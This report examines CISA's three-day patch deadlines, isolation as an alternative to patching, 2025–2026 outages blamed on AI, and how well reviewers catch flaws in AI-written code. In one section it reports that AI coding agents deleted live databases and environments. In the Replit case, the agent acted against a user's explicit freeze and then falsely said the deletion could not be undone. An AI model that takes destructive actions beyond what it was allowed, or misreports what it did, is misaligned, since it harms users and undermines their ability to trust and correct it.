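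| | Automated, total control | Automated, partial control | Not automated, total control | Not automated, partial control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed, known exploited | 3 days + triage | 3 days | 3 days + triage | 14 days |
| Exposed, not known exploited | 3 days | 14 days | 14 days | 60 days |
| Not exposed, known exploited | 3 days + triage | 14 days | 14 days | 14 days |
| Not exposed, not known exploited | 60 days | 60 days | Next upgrade | Next upgrade |

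"Triage" is forensic triage, a check for signs that an attacker has already broken in.

Published accounts simplify this table in conflicting ways. CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way* reports that the deadline depends on how many criteria a flaw meets. That is nearly right, since meeting three or four always means three days, but a flaw that meets only one may have 14 days, 60 days or no fixed date, depending on the criterion. Tenable's *CISA BOD 26-04* (2026), a guide from a security company, assigns three days and triage to every known exploited flaw that gives total control. In the table, such a flaw has 14 days if the machine is not exposed and the attack can't be automated. An agency that followed the guide would needlessly give up 11 days of testing on some internal systems.

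Agencies had to revise their policies at once and their procedures within 60 days. The deadlines in the table bind them from 7 December 2026, according to FedRAMP (2026), the federal programme that certifies cloud services. Short deadlines were already common by then. *CISA Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV)*, CVEFeed.io's copy of the catalogue, lists a flaw in a website editor that CISA added on 16 June with a deadline of 19 June. It also lists three-day deadlines from late May, before the directive existed. On 27 October, *CISA gives federal agencies until Thursday to address exploited PHP flaws* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported a deadline two days away.

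The three days are calendar days, so weekends count (IANS Research, *Prep for CISA's New Patch Requirements and Timelines*, 2026). In cases that require triage, CISA's guidance recommends collecting evidence and then applying critical patches within 24 hours of the flaw entering the catalogue, according to Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk*. That leaves almost no time for a waiting period. Even in the full three days, a nightly batch job would run only three times.

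CISA responds that few flaws fall into this group. At one large agency, 1 percent did, and 60 percent could wait for the next upgrade, CyberScoop reports. CISA officials also cite Verizon's finding that organisations fully fixed only 26 percent of the flaws in the catalogue in 2025, with a median time of 43 days. This strongly supports ranking flaws by risk, but is weaker evidence that agencies can meet the shortest deadline. Tod Beardsley, who used to run the catalogue at CISA, wrote on LinkedIn that he expects three-day deadlines to be frequent and doubts that more than a hundred agencies can meet them. The law firm Wiley Rein, in *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026), calls the timelines "aggressive, bordering on unrealistic".

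None of the four criteria concerns the patch itself, so a well-tested one-line fix and a hurried rewrite of a payment program have the same deadline if the flaws they fix rank the same. The deadlines in the table also don't depend on what the machine does, although the ranking method behind the directive, as Netzer describes it, includes a system's importance to the agency's mission and to people's well-being.

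### What the directive allows besides patching

Agencies may fix a vulnerable system, disable it or take it off the internet, according to iTnews' *US gov shortens cyber fix window to three days*. Inside Privacy confirms that taking it off the internet can change the deadline for fixing it. If an exposed machine has a flaw that would give an automated attack total control, but nobody is known to exploit it, disconnecting the machine extends the deadline from three days to 60, which is enough time for a proper staged rollout. If attackers already exploit the flaw, the agency still has three days even if it disconnects the machine.

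The rule's most generous provision for legacy systems is the deferral to the next scheduled major upgrade or rebuild. The Bureau of Reclamation's dam system went 21 years without one. A flaw in an old internal system could stay open for years without breaking the rule, as long as nobody starts exploiting it.

According to Wiley Rein, agencies that have severe difficulty installing a patch are supposed to contact CISA, but the directive doesn't address flaws for which no patch exists. The catalogue partly fills that gap, since its entries include instructions to apply the vendor's mitigations or stop using the product. FedRAMP gives cloud providers more flexibility. They don't have to remove a flaw fully once they have reduced its risk to the point where an attacker can no longer automate the attack or reach the flaw from the internet.

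The directive covers federal civilian information systems, including those that contractors run for an agency, and exempts national security systems and certain military and intelligence systems. It doesn't bind a private power company or a city waterworks. Nozomi Networks, in a guide for federal agencies, concludes that the directive covers industrial devices that are part of an agency's information system. Nozomi sells monitoring for such devices and gains from a broad reading, but its reading fits the directive's wording, which makes no exception for them.

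The Bureau of Reclamation's dam system would then probably be covered. Because the bureau keeps it off the internet, most of its flaws would either have a 60-day deadline or wait for the next upgrade. But the deadline would be three days for a known exploited flaw that allowed an automated takeover, even on components that can't accept updates. There, the bureau would have to disable or replace something, or ask CISA for help. Some weaknesses in industrial systems never receive an identification number, as Claroty notes, so the ranking misses them.

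### Isolation in place of a patch

Cisco's security research group, Talos, and the OT Cybersecurity Coalition, an industrial security trade group, argue for isolating old equipment that owners can't readily patch. ("OT", or operational technology, means the computers that run physical machinery.) Isolation usually means segmentation, or dividing a network so that only a few approved machines can communicate with the old one. The reasoning holds up fairly well on its own, though both groups have a commercial interest in this advice. Cisco sells network equipment, and the coalition's founders include the security companies Claroty, Nozomi and Tenable.

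Isolation doesn't change the program, so it can't introduce a mistake into a calculation or delay a scan. It works even if the manufacturer has closed, and one barrier can shield a machine from many flaws, including some that nobody has found. Help Net Security's *CISA orders federal agencies to "patch smarter"* quotes CISA's point that attackers inside a network rely mainly on stolen passwords and badly configured systems, which patches don't fix. CISA recommends segmentation there, and its *Primary Mitigations to Reduce Cyber Threats to Operational Technology* also recommends it for industrial systems.

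The same patch can be worth installing immediately at one plant but not at another. Suppose engineers think a patch has a 2 percent chance of causing a $5 million stoppage, for an expected cost of $100,000, and that testing it at the next planned stop, six months away, would remove most of that risk. If the controller is on the internet and has a 10 percent chance of suffering a $10 million attack before then, waiting has an expected cost of $1 million, and the plant should patch now. If isolating the controller cuts the chance of an attack to 0.5 percent, the expected cost of waiting falls to $50,000, and the plant should wait. Nobody knows these probabilities well, and flaws found by AI are probably raising the chance of an attack.

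A system can also be less isolated than its owner believes, as with the link between the business and control networks at the Hatch nuclear plant. An earlier case at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio is more relevant to the choice between isolating and patching. In January 2003 the Slammer worm entered the plant's network through a contractor's connection that bypassed the firewall, and it disabled a display of the reactor's main safety readings for nearly five hours. The reactor was already shut down for repairs. Microsoft had released a patch for the flaw the worm exploited six months earlier, but the plant had not installed it.

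Even a machine with no network connection sometimes has to exchange files with the outside world. The Stuxnet worm, discovered in 2010, reached the controllers at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant although they were not connected to the internet, most likely on a USB drive. Engineers use the same route to bring in a new control program or copy records out for a regulator.

Isolation is also a change to a live system, and it can break things. If a firewall rule blocks a connection that nobody documented, a nightly file transfer may fail, and so will the batch jobs that need the file. Undoing the rule is usually much easier than undoing a patch, because the old program and its data are still in place. A bank can also stage the change by spending a month, including a month-end, logging the traffic that a new rule would block before enforcing it. The log may still miss a connection used only once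 a year.

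## Outages attributed to AI tools and AI-driven patching, 2025–2026

Since mid-2025, engineers, journalists and politicians have blamed AI for quite a few failures, though nobody blamed it for the earlier ones at Knight Capital, the Royal Bank of Scotland or CrowdStrike. Their evidence ranges from an engineer's own published account to the word of three unnamed people. In some incidents an AI agent made the damaging change itself, while in others AI at most found the flaws that people were hurrying to fix. Nobody has shown that AI contributed to two of the largest outages of November 2026.

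| Incident | What failed | AI's role | Who disputes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replit, July 2025 | One customer's database | AI-applied | Nobody |
| AWS, December 2025 | A cost-reporting service in one Chinese region | AI-applied | Amazon accepts that an AI tool was involved but blames access settings |
| Amazon's shop, March 2026 | Website and app | Some part in one of several incidents | Amazon says AI was not the cause |
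| Microsoft 365, 12 November 2026 | Email and other office services | None shown | – |
| FAA, 13 November 2026 | The air traffic control network | None shown | – |
| NSA and several banks, mid-November 2026 | Internal communications, online banking | Probably AI-found flaws | Official explanations are vaguer or different |

### Agents that changed live systems

Replit sells an AI agent that builds and runs web applications from written instructions. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, an investor who founded the software business community SaaStr, was nine days into a trial when the agent deleted his live database, which held records on about 1,200 executives and nearly as many companies. Lemkin had declared a freeze and repeatedly told the agent to change nothing without permission. The agent then wrongly reported that the deletion could not be rolled back, but Lemkin tried a rollback and recovered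 the data.

The facts of this case are unusually well established because Lemkin published the exchanges as they happened, and Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and agreed that the deletion should never have been possible. Lemkin's freeze was only an instruction in a chat, and nothing in the system enforced it. In response, Replit separated its customers' test databases from their live ones.

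*An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database* (Nolan, 2026) describes how Anthropic's agent Claude Code deleted a website's network, services and a database with years of course records while the engineer Alexey Grigorev was using it to update the site. Grigorev managed his cloud equipment with Terraform, a program that creates and deletes equipment according to a list of what it manages. He had mistakenly set up a new laptop without the list, so Terraform started building duplicates of things that already existed. When the agent later cleaned up, it used the old list, which included the live system. Grigorev recovered the data with help from Amazon's cloud division, AWS, and blamed himself for letting the agent both make and carry out the changes.

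AWS had an incident in mid-December 2025. Four people told the Financial Times that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make changes to a customer-facing system, and that Kiro deleted and rebuilt the environment, causing a 13-hour interruption. Several employees confirmed another incident involving Amazon Q Developer. A senior employee called the outages small but "entirely foreseeable". The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarizes the newspaper's report and Amazon's reply.

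Amazon blames misconfigured access controls. It says the engineer had broader permissions than expected, that Kiro asks for authorisation by default, and that the same thing could have happened with any tool or by hand. It calls AI's involvement a coincidence. Amazon also says the December event affected only AWS Cost Explorer, which shows customers what they spend, in one of two regions in mainland China, and that the Q Developer incident did not affect any customer-facing service.

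The two sides disagree mainly about what to call the cause. The deletion could not have happened with narrower permissions. It might not have happened with a human engineer either, since deleting a working environment is an unusual way to fix a fault in it. The Financial Times also reported that AWS gave its AI tools the same permissions as the person running them, and that the engineers in both incidents didn't need a second person's approval, which AWS would normally require. AWS has since made peer review mandatory for access to live systems, which suggests that one engineer's settings were not the whole problem.

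The evidence for AI's role in Amazon's outages of March 2026 is weaker. The company's shopping website and app failed several times, and internal documents seen by CNBC and the Financial Times listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a "trend of incidents". CNBC reported that the reference to AI was deleted before the meeting about the outages. Nolan quotes Amazon as saying that only one incident involved AI, and that its cause was a user error which the company's systems allowed to spread too far. Amazon also said that none of the incidents involved AI-written code, and that an engineer had followed bad advice that an AI tool drew from an outdated internal wiki.

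Neither the line in the draft nor its deletion proves much. Whoever wrote it may have had data or only a hunch, and whoever removed it may have been correcting a mistake or protecting the company. The Financial Times reported that junior and mid-level engineers would afterwards need a senior engineer's approval for AI-assisted changes, which suggests that some managers took the problem seriously. The outdated wiki should worry the owner of a legacy system most, because most of the documentation for such a system is old.

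In the first three cases, the controls on what each agent could access failed, and methods for checking patches would have done little to help. A command that deletes a database is valid code, and testers can't compare an old program with a new one if the agent has deleted the environment. The owners were lucky that they could rebuild a cloud system or restore its data fairly quickly. A payment system from 1964 would take far longer to rebuild, if anyone could do it at all.

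### The NSA and the banks

In the week of 16 November 2026, an internal communications system at the National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic intelligence agency, went down, and customers of Bank of America, Wells Fargo and JPMorgan Chase had trouble with their accounts. The claim that AI-driven patching was responsible comes largely from one Washington Sun story. *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that three people familiar with private talks told the Sun that Wall Street executives and the NSA had given members of Congress this explanation. By this account, the organisations had run AI models on their own systems, found serious flaws, and hurried to fix them because attackers have similar tools, and the fixes had temporarily overwhelmed the systems.

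A spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner supported the story, telling Forlini that botched patches were linked to both the NSA outage and the "banking outages". Warner is vice chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, so his staff may well have heard the NSA's explanation directly.

In *Senate Intel Vice Chair Warner Statement on Network Outages* (2026), Senator Warner said the evidence so far pointed to "legitimate efforts to secure our systems" and that investigators still had to determine what happened. As IANS's *US Senator says recent outages show no sign of cyberattack so far* (2026) notes, his statement named no affected system, disclosed no technical findings and established no common cause.

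The NSA said only that its service had deteriorated temporarily during scheduled routine maintenance and that its mission-critical capabilities had kept working. *Did Bank CEOs and the NSA Tell Congress AI Patches Caused the* (2026), from the little-known fact-checking site Crosscheck, rates the Sun's claim misleading because explanations from the NSA, JPMorgan and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) contradict it. That verdict seems too harsh in the NSA's case, since scheduled maintenance normally includes installing patches and both explanations may be true. The FAA's explanation is relevant only if the claim covers every outage that month, and the Sun's sources were talking about the NSA and the banks. Crosscheck's other verdict, that nobody has proved a general wave of patch failures, is fairer.

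Crosscheck published six days before Moynihan, Bank of America's chief executive, made his remark about AI patching. His remark is the best evidence on the banks because he was speaking on the record about his own industry. But he was also reassuring customers that their money was safe, and extra security work is a more flattering explanation for the outages than a mistake. A source at one large bank separately told The Straits Times that the bank was rushing to deal with many recent patches and had a lot of work left. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which regulates national banks, has sent lenders questions about the outages.

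### Whether a model wrote the patches

Nobody quoted in this coverage has said a model wrote the failed patches. The Sun's sources said models found the flaws. Warner talked about the speed of finding flaws and the pressure to install fixes. The phrase "AI-driven patches" and Moynihan's phrase both leave open whether AI wrote or installed the fixes.

The closest comment is from Amit Shah, who runs the AI company InstaLILY. He told Forlini that a model may not know what else breaks when a flaw is fixed, and that the person approving the patch "sees a recommendation, not the systems it touches". That implies a tool that proposes fixes. But Shah was speaking as an outside expert and didn't claim to know what had happened inside any of the banks.

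The banks may not know whether AI wrote the patches they installed, because many come from suppliers such as Microsoft, which do not usually tell customers who or what wrote each line. Some of the November patches probably contained AI-written code, since so much new code now does, but that would not show that the AI-written parts failed. The evidence therefore supports flaws found by AI as a probable cause of the trouble at the NSA and some banks, but it does not show whether patches written or applied by AI played a part.

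### How fast the number of fixes has grown

Published counts of the flaws Microsoft fixes each month appear to conflict. Stanciuc cites the Wall Street Journal's count of about 1,400 in October 2026, a record, up from about 170 a year earlier. The Straits Times reports that the security company Qualys counted more than 1,200 in November, nearly 20 times as many as in November 2025. Goldstein (2026), in *The massive (AI?) cyber outages revealed every board's blind spot on ROI*, cites the journalist Brian Krebs's count of nearly 1,100 for November.

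| Month | Flaws fixed in 2026 | Flaws fixed in 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| October | About 1,400 | About 170 | 8 times |
| November | 1,100 to 1,200 | About 60 | 18 to 20 times |
| Both months | 2,500 to 2,600 | About 230 | 11 times |

The growth rate appears to have doubled between October and November, although Microsoft fixed fewer flaws in November than in October. The rate rose because the comparison month, November 2025, was unusually quiet. The elevenfold increase over the two months combined is a better summary than either published comparison. The two November counts probably differ because some counters leave out flaws in Microsoft's cloud services and web browser, and because the counts were made on different dates.

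Administrators don't install a separate patch for each of the 1,200 flaws, because Microsoft combines most Windows fixes into one monthly update for each version. The number of installations has therefore grown much less than the number of flaws. But each update now changes more code, and an administrator who finds that one fix breaks an old program usually has to remove the whole update, including the important fixes. Other suppliers are fixing more flaws too. Apple fixed more than 300 in a single release in October, according to Goldstein. Anne Neuberger, a former White House cybersecurity official who is now an investor, told Reuters that AI lets companies find ten times more vulnerabilities. Her figure is close to the elevenfold growth, although she gave no source for it.

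The timing also gives weak support to the patching theory. The trouble at the banks began about a week after Microsoft released its main monthly updates on November 10, 2026. However, Microsoft 365 failed two days after the same release, and the cause of that failure turned out to be four months old.

### The Microsoft 365 outage

Microsoft's email, Teams and other office services failed at 16:20 UTC on 12 November and were not fully restored until 16:10 the next day, according to 365Fanatic's *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026*. The outage reached 74 countries. Constantin's *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug* (2026) traces it to an update from July.

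Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026) attributes the outage to a hidden Windows defect on the gateway servers, which pass users' connections through to their mailboxes. The defect existed only in a configuration that the email service uses, not on ordinary Windows computers, and it made a server stop responding under heavy load. Load rose on 12 November because planned maintenance had taken some servers out of service, Microsoft had shifted Teams traffic onto the email gateways, and it was the busiest part of the North American day. Microsoft says this combination was within normal limits and would have been harmless without the defect.

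Suppose ten servers can each carry 100 units of traffic and normally carry 70. If two are taken down for maintenance, the other eight carry 87.5 each, which is still within capacity. But if a defect makes servers hang above 85, the system moves traffic from the first one that hangs to the other seven, which then carry 100 each and hang even sooner. Such a defect could go unnoticed from July to November because no server had gone above 85. Lacsina reports in *Microsoft reveals how July software bug triggered global outage* that more than 80 percent of the affected gateway servers stopped responding on the day of the actual outage.

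A rule that halts a rollout when machines crash would not have prevented this outage, because the first group would have run the July update for months without crashing. A laboratory test under extreme load might have caught the bug, but the newer servers in daily use proved more vulnerable than the ones in Microsoft's test labs, according to iTnews' *Microsoft says three-month-old bug behind global M365 outage*. Owners of legacy systems usually have the opposite problem, with test equipment newer than the live system, but this can also cause tests to miss a bug.

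Roda reports in *When nobody checks the work* that Microsoft has said the outage had nothing to do with a cyberattack or AI agents. That does not rule out that a model helped write the July code, but nobody has produced evidence that one did.

### The FAA ground stop

At about 3:30 p.m. Eastern time on 13 November, instability spread through 17 of the 22 centres from which the FAA guides aircraft between airports. The agency stopped departures across the country until 8:15 p.m., the longest such halt since September 2001. According to the FAA's account in Hanson (2026), *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling*, some 1,000 connection attempts arrived every four to five seconds and destabilised the agency's ageing network equipment. Early findings pointed to a radar site in Amarillo, Texas, and a radio site in El Dorado, Arkansas, where the contractor L3Harris had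 been installing a new router (a device that directs traffic between networks). The network stabilised once L3Harris blocked both sites.

L3Harris (2026) published its explanation on 30 November. It said two types of router were incompatible and a recent change of one circuit from copper wire to fibre had made the problem worse, causing a "flooding" of messages. The incompatibility emerged "despite years of exhaustive technical analysis, testing and qualification" of the network's equipment. The company has asked a router manufacturer to modify its software.

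Everyone involved has a reason to prefer a particular explanation. The FAA identified the routers where the flood began as Juniper devices, switched off the function responsible on more than 60 others, and stopped installing new ones. Hewlett Packard Enterprise, which owns Juniper, replied that its device worked exactly as L3Harris had configured it. *L3Harris Technologies* (Burke, 2026) reports that the company also said it doesn't make the router that needs new software. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy blamed either the contractor or faulty equipment, and said L3Harris had been slow to find the problem. He is also asking for $50 billion to modernise air traffic control, according to *L3Harris blames router incompatibility in US ground stop* (The Straits Times, 2026), and the failure of an old network strengthens his case for the money.

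FAA administrator Bryan Bedford told a House hearing on 1 December that a contractor had accidentally set off the ground stop while trying to solve a network problem (Chappell, 2026, *FAA head details causes behind November national ground stop*). His account is consistent with the L3Harris statement. A Senate committee scheduled a hearing titled "Preventing the Next Ground Stop" for the next day. None of the parties has suggested that AI found, wrote or installed anything. The FAA had expanded an AI system for planning air traffic three days before the failure, which raised suspicion, but officials have not linked the two.

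The damage is hard to measure. The FAA lists about 12,462 cancelled flights but says the ground stop did not directly cause all of them. The figure of more than 18,000 flights and 1.5 million passengers covers three days of disruption.

This case shows a weakness in staged rollout. L3Harris was changing the network one site at a time. It says it has moved thousands of sites and connections to fibre, largely without interrupting service, and it had finished more than 70 percent of the work. Working site by site didn't confine the failure to one site, because the sites shared a network and a fault at one could flood the rest. Roda notes that backup communications ran on the same network too. Updating a first group of machines contains a failure only if that group can't reach the others. L3Harris had also tested its routers for years, but the fault lay in how two types behaved together after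 the line between them changed.

A similar FAA outage in 2009, also caused without AI, delayed 820 flights. The Transportation Department's inspector general traced it to a router that a technician from Harris, a predecessor of L3Harris, had misconfigured.

### Competing explanations

Officials and experts have offered five explanations for the outages of 2026: too many patches, too little time to test them, old systems, errors by AI, and ordinary mistakes during changes. Most of these explanations are compatible, though people often present them as competing.

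Goldstein reports that the organisations attributed the November outages to a months-old fix, a router installation, a disaster-recovery test and a software bug. Ordinary change failure is therefore the best-supported explanation for the outages that have been explained. It doesn't explain why so many happened in one week, but the number of patches could. Suppose a bank makes 200 changes a month and one change in 1,000 causes a serious outage. It will have an outage about every five months. If it makes 2,000 changes a month at the same failure rate, it will have two outages a month. If it also tests each change less and the failure rate doubles, it will have four a month.

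Many security specialists think rushed patching caused some of the outages. Nikesh Arora, head of the security company Palo Alto Networks, wrote that some were "a consequence of a deluge of patches". Yuval Itzchakov of the firm A Security told The Straits Times that emergency patches now go into core infrastructure within hours, often without full testing. Goldstein, a former chief information officer of Chicago, recalls that his teams used to let a patch "bake in" while other organisations discovered its faults, but says there is no longer time for that. *Recent tech outages raise concerns over how agencies, businesses maintain critical systems* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports a similar warning from former security officials. Several of these people sell security products, and none was speaking for an organisation that had an outage.

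Both theories explain the bank outages well but the two failures with published causes poorly. Microsoft's defect had been in place since July, and L3Harris was replacing copper lines on a schedule unrelated to AI-found flaws. The November cluster may be partly coincidence and partly a result of attention, since small outages become news once the public is worried. Disruptions are also common. In a 2026 survey by the consultancy KPMG, 40 percent of US technology leaders reported weekly disruptions caused by weaknesses in their basic IT systems.

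The government often blames old systems. Tangermann quotes the homeland security secretary, Markwayne Mullin, who said that "new technology" was being pushed "on top of really old computer systems". *Legacy tech issue led to FAA's nationwide ground stop* (Konkel, 2026) reports that early statements about the ground stop also blamed a legacy technology problem. Age probably made the FAA's failure spread further, because old equipment could not cope with the flood. But a new router started the failure, and at Microsoft the newer servers were the weaker ones. In both cases the danger came from combining equipment that nobody had tested together, which is normal during the long replacement of a legacy system.

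Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance defends the rush to patch. He told Forlini that the number of flaws should peak and then decline as organisations fix the underlying problems, and he compares the outages to closing a bridge to repair a crack. The comparison is partly reasonable. Attackers were exploiting flaws in PHP within days of the November warning, and an organisation that had waited a month to patch might have suffered something worse than an outage. But engineers close a bridge deliberately before repairing it, while several of these organisations learned that their systems were down when customers complained.

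AI errors clearly caused the damage at Replit and in Grigorev's system, and on most readings they contributed to the AWS interruption. There is no evidence that they contributed to the November incident.

### Surveys that blame AI code

Vendors' surveys are far more alarming. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *AI code causes real world production outages*, reports a survey by Undo, a company that sells debugging tools. Of 300 senior engineering leaders at large US and UK companies, 81 percent said their organisation had suffered a production incident or outage linked to AI coding tools in the past six months. More than nine in ten had seen serious defects, inefficient code or missed bugs reach production. The leaders also estimated that 35 percent of AI-generated code goes live before their teams fully understand it.

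The 81 percent figure is very weak evidence on whether AI code is riskier than human code. Suppose AI is involved in 30 percent of a company's changes and the company has five incidents in six months. If AI code fails as often as human code, the chance that at least one of the five involves AI is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83 percent, so a survey of such companies would find nearly the same figure. Large companies with complex software usually have many more than five incidents in six months, so 81 percent could even be lower than one would expect if AI and human code were equally risky.

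Undo's survey can't show how risky AI code is, because it asked leaders for their impressions. Measuring risk would require the number of incidents from AI code and from human code, and the share of changes each accounted for. "Linked to" can also mean anything from a proven cause to a suspicion, and an "incident" can be a brief slowdown. Undo benefits if readers conclude that they need help with debugging. The survey is better evidence on how engineers spend their time, though here too it relies on managers' estimates, which were 16.9 hours a week debugging and 9.8 writing code.

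CodeRabbit, which sells automated code review, did compare AI code with human code. Nolan reports that its December 2025 report covered 470 sets of proposed changes to open-source projects and found about 1.7 times as many problems in the AI-written ones. This is a better design, but it counts problems flagged in review, not outages. Some of the changes labelled as human probably also contained AI code, which would hide part of the difference. Nolan also cites a claim by Apiiro, a security company, that developers who use AI introduce ten times more security issues. Those developers also tend to write more code, so the difference per change would be smaller.

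METR, an evaluation group with no such product to sell, found that human reviewers would have rejected about half of the AI solutions that passed a well-known coding test. Le and colleagues similarly found that many patches that stop a crash fail the developers' own tests. Both studies assessed the quality of code before anyone installed it. No one has publicly measured how often that code causes outages compared with human code of the same kind and size.

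### COBOL, PLC programs and firmware

No public incident appears to involve an AI-written patch to COBOL, firmware or a PLC's control program. Replit's customer, Grigorev and AWS were all running modern cloud software. The ground stop involved network equipment, but according to published accounts, a contractor's installation triggered it and no patch was involved.

The outage record is weak evidence that AI-generated patches for legacy systems are safe. Very few of these patches may be running yet. The banks whose systems failed in November very likely keep accounts in COBOL, but none of the published explanations identifies the program that broke or the author of the patch that broke it. Outage counts would also miss a patch that produces wrong totals or disables an emergency shutdown without causing an outage.

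The ground stop may soon lead to a test of this kind. L3Harris has requested a change to a router's software as the lasting fix, but the FAA can't stop the network to test it. Neither L3Harris nor the FAA has named the manufacturer that will write the new software.

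## Human review, vendor approval and the rules for changes

Before the FAA installs the new router software, someone will have to sign off on it. Most organisations that run critical systems require a named person to approve each change. The signature makes that person responsible for the change, and organisations also take it to mean that someone competent checked for mistakes. Recent experiments suggest that people who check AI-written code miss many mistakes.

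### How well reviewers catch errors

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 programmers to build small Python functions with a coding agent. In a third of the tasks, the agent's code had a silent defect that broke a stated requirement but passed the task's checks. The instructions warned that these checks covered only basic functionality, but participants fixed the defect in only 28 of these 71 tasks. In 34 of the other 43, they rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5.

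Participants spent 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 on those where they missed it, partly because repairs take time too. After the first round they saw their results, and their success rate rose from 28 to 51 percent, though practice may explain some of the gain. A visible failure made them more alert, but apparently not for long. They caught half of the silent defects that came right after a visible failure, but only one of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. These numbers are small, but if the pattern holds, a reviewer could easily miss an occasional bad patch in a long run of good ones.

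A second reviewer helps less than a manager might expect, because reviewers tend to miss the same defects. Participants in the experiment caught the hardest defect 8 percent of the time and the easiest 75 percent. If half of all defects were like the hardest and half like the easiest, one reviewer would catch about 42 percent of them and two would catch about 55 percent. A manager who assumed that every defect was equally hard to spot would expect two reviewers to catch 66 percent.

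Labelling code as AI-written does not make reviewers much more careful. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) tracked the eyes of 32 practitioners as they read human-written Python files in which some passages were labelled as the work of a fictional AI tool. Participants looked at the labelled code for up to 60 percent longer, but their eye movements showed no closer reading. The researchers planted faults in the files but did not measure how many the participants found.

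Reviewers may also prefer a patch because they think a person wrote it. Iannone, Camporese and colleagues (2026), in *Human Reviewers' Attitudes Toward LLM-generated Security Patches*, asked students and professionals to choose the better patch from each of several pairs, then falsely told them that a person had written one of the two. Some participants switched to the "human" patch, although models had written both. Most ignored the label and favoured patches that explained the repair clearly and preserved the program's functions. Both patches in each pair were sound as far as the researchers could tell, so the experiment measured preference, not the ability to catch errors. Some participants also read the code carelessly. The researchers discarded 26 of 119 responses because the participants got most of the simple questions about the code wrong, such as how many methods it contained.

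Careful reviewers can still disagree about whether a patch is right. In *Towards a Human-in-the-Loop Framework for Reliable Patch Evaluation Using an LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), human raters agreed unanimously on 70.4 percent of 115 patches. The researchers found that a shared list of criteria makes judgements more consistent. Experts corrected a model's draft list once for each bug, and a model then used the corrected list to judge every patch for that bug. The model's judgement was good where the human raters agreed, but only moderate across all 115 patches. An expert's time may therefore be better spent stating what a correct fix must do than reading each candidate.

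Monperrus (2026), in *The End of Code Review*, argues that organisations should stop depending on human reviewers because people approve AI-written code that looks right and passes its tests, and can't keep up with the amount of it. Monperrus would have independent agents review the code and call in a person when they are unsure or the change is risky. The essay reports no new experiment. To address blind spots that models share, Monperrus proposes running several agents, possibly on different models, and requiring them to agree. The findings of Bai and colleagues suggest that using different models is essential, since tools built on one model often made the same mistake. Monperrus keeps human approval for high-risk changes and for regulated code, where a named person must be legally accountable. That exception would cover much of the software in banks, tax agencies and power plants.

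### Who can still read the code

In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, beginners fixed 17 percent of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39 percent and advanced programmers 57 percent, although only six beginners and seven advanced programmers took part. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

The most skilled COBOL programmers are retiring. Sonar (2026), a company that sells code-checking software, points out that a shortage of COBOL programmers is also a shortage of COBOL reviewers. Nobody seems to have counted the people who can read old control code.

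However, AI could widen this group by explaining the code. A model can describe an undocumented COBOL paragraph in plain language, and an expert who has not yet retired can correct the description. Sonar thinks this could make a newcomer productive in weeks instead of months. It also gives the main objection, that someone who learned a program from a model is poorly placed to notice when the model is subtly wrong.

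The Python experiment partly supports the objection, because beginners did much worse than advanced programmers even though every participant could ask the agent about its code. But the agent had also written the faulty code, so its explanations were not independent. No published study appears to have tested whether AI explanations help a newcomer to COBOL recognise a bad patch.

Texas McCombs' *AI Is Quick but Risky for Updating Old Software* summarises interviews that the business professor Edward Anderson and two colleagues held with dozens of programmers. Anderson wants someone with long experience to check what AI writes for old systems. He also wants companies to make mentoring part of senior programmers' performance goals, which only works if the mentoring starts before those programmers leave.

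Rule-based checkers can do some of the reading for reviewers. COBOL's EVALUATE statement chooses an action according to a value, and if the programmer leaves out the WHEN OTHER branch, the program silently ignores any value not on the list. A checker such as Sonar's flags this omission every time, even when a tired reviewer would miss it, but it can't tell whether the listed actions are right.

### What the standards require before a change

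Brian Blakley, head of security at Bellini Capital, says in *Bellini Capital CISO on AI security governance* (Zorz, 2026) that AI finds flaws faster but fixing them still takes time. The defender has to judge the effect on the business, validate the patch, test its compatibility, get approval and negotiate a maintenance window. Four documents set out much of this work for industrial systems.

| Document | Who follows it | What it asks for |
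|---|---|---|
| NIST SP 800-82, revised in 2023 | Voluntary guidance, written mainly for US operators | Test patches offline for side effects, install them in planned outages, and use compensating controls where patching is impractical |
| IEC TR 62443-2-3, 2015 | Recommendations for plant owners and their suppliers | The supplier tests each patch and reports whether it approves it; the owner then tests and authorises it separately |
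| NERC CIP-010 | Mandatory for much of the North American power grid | Authorise and document each change, check its effect on security controls, and verify where the software came from |
| IEC 61508, 2010 edition | Makers and users of safety systems, often because a contract or regulator requires it | Analyse the effects of a change on safety, then repeat the affected development and checking steps |

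None of the four has a separate rule for AI-written code, so their requirements for changes apply whether a person or an AI wrote the patch. A US agency also has to fit any testing into the deadlines of BOD 26-04.

The grid rule is the strictest legally. At the most important sites, such as large control centres, a utility must normally test a change in an environment that models the live one and record how the two differ. The test is meant to confirm only that the change has not weakened the required security controls, so a patch could pass and still miscalculate the load on a power line. A companion standard, CIP-007, gives utilities 35 days to assess a new security patch and another 35 to install it or write a plan for reducing the risk.

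IEC 61508 covers functional safety, which is protection that depends on equipment working correctly, such as a valve closing when pressure is too high. It ranks safety functions from safety integrity level (SIL) 1 to SIL 4, the strictest. At every level, it highly recommends analysing the impact of a software change and verifying the changed module again. It highly recommends revalidating the complete system at SIL 3 and SIL 4, recommends it at SIL 2, and makes no recommendation at SIL 1. Assessors also have to be more independent as the level rises, and at SIL 4 they should come from a separate organisation.

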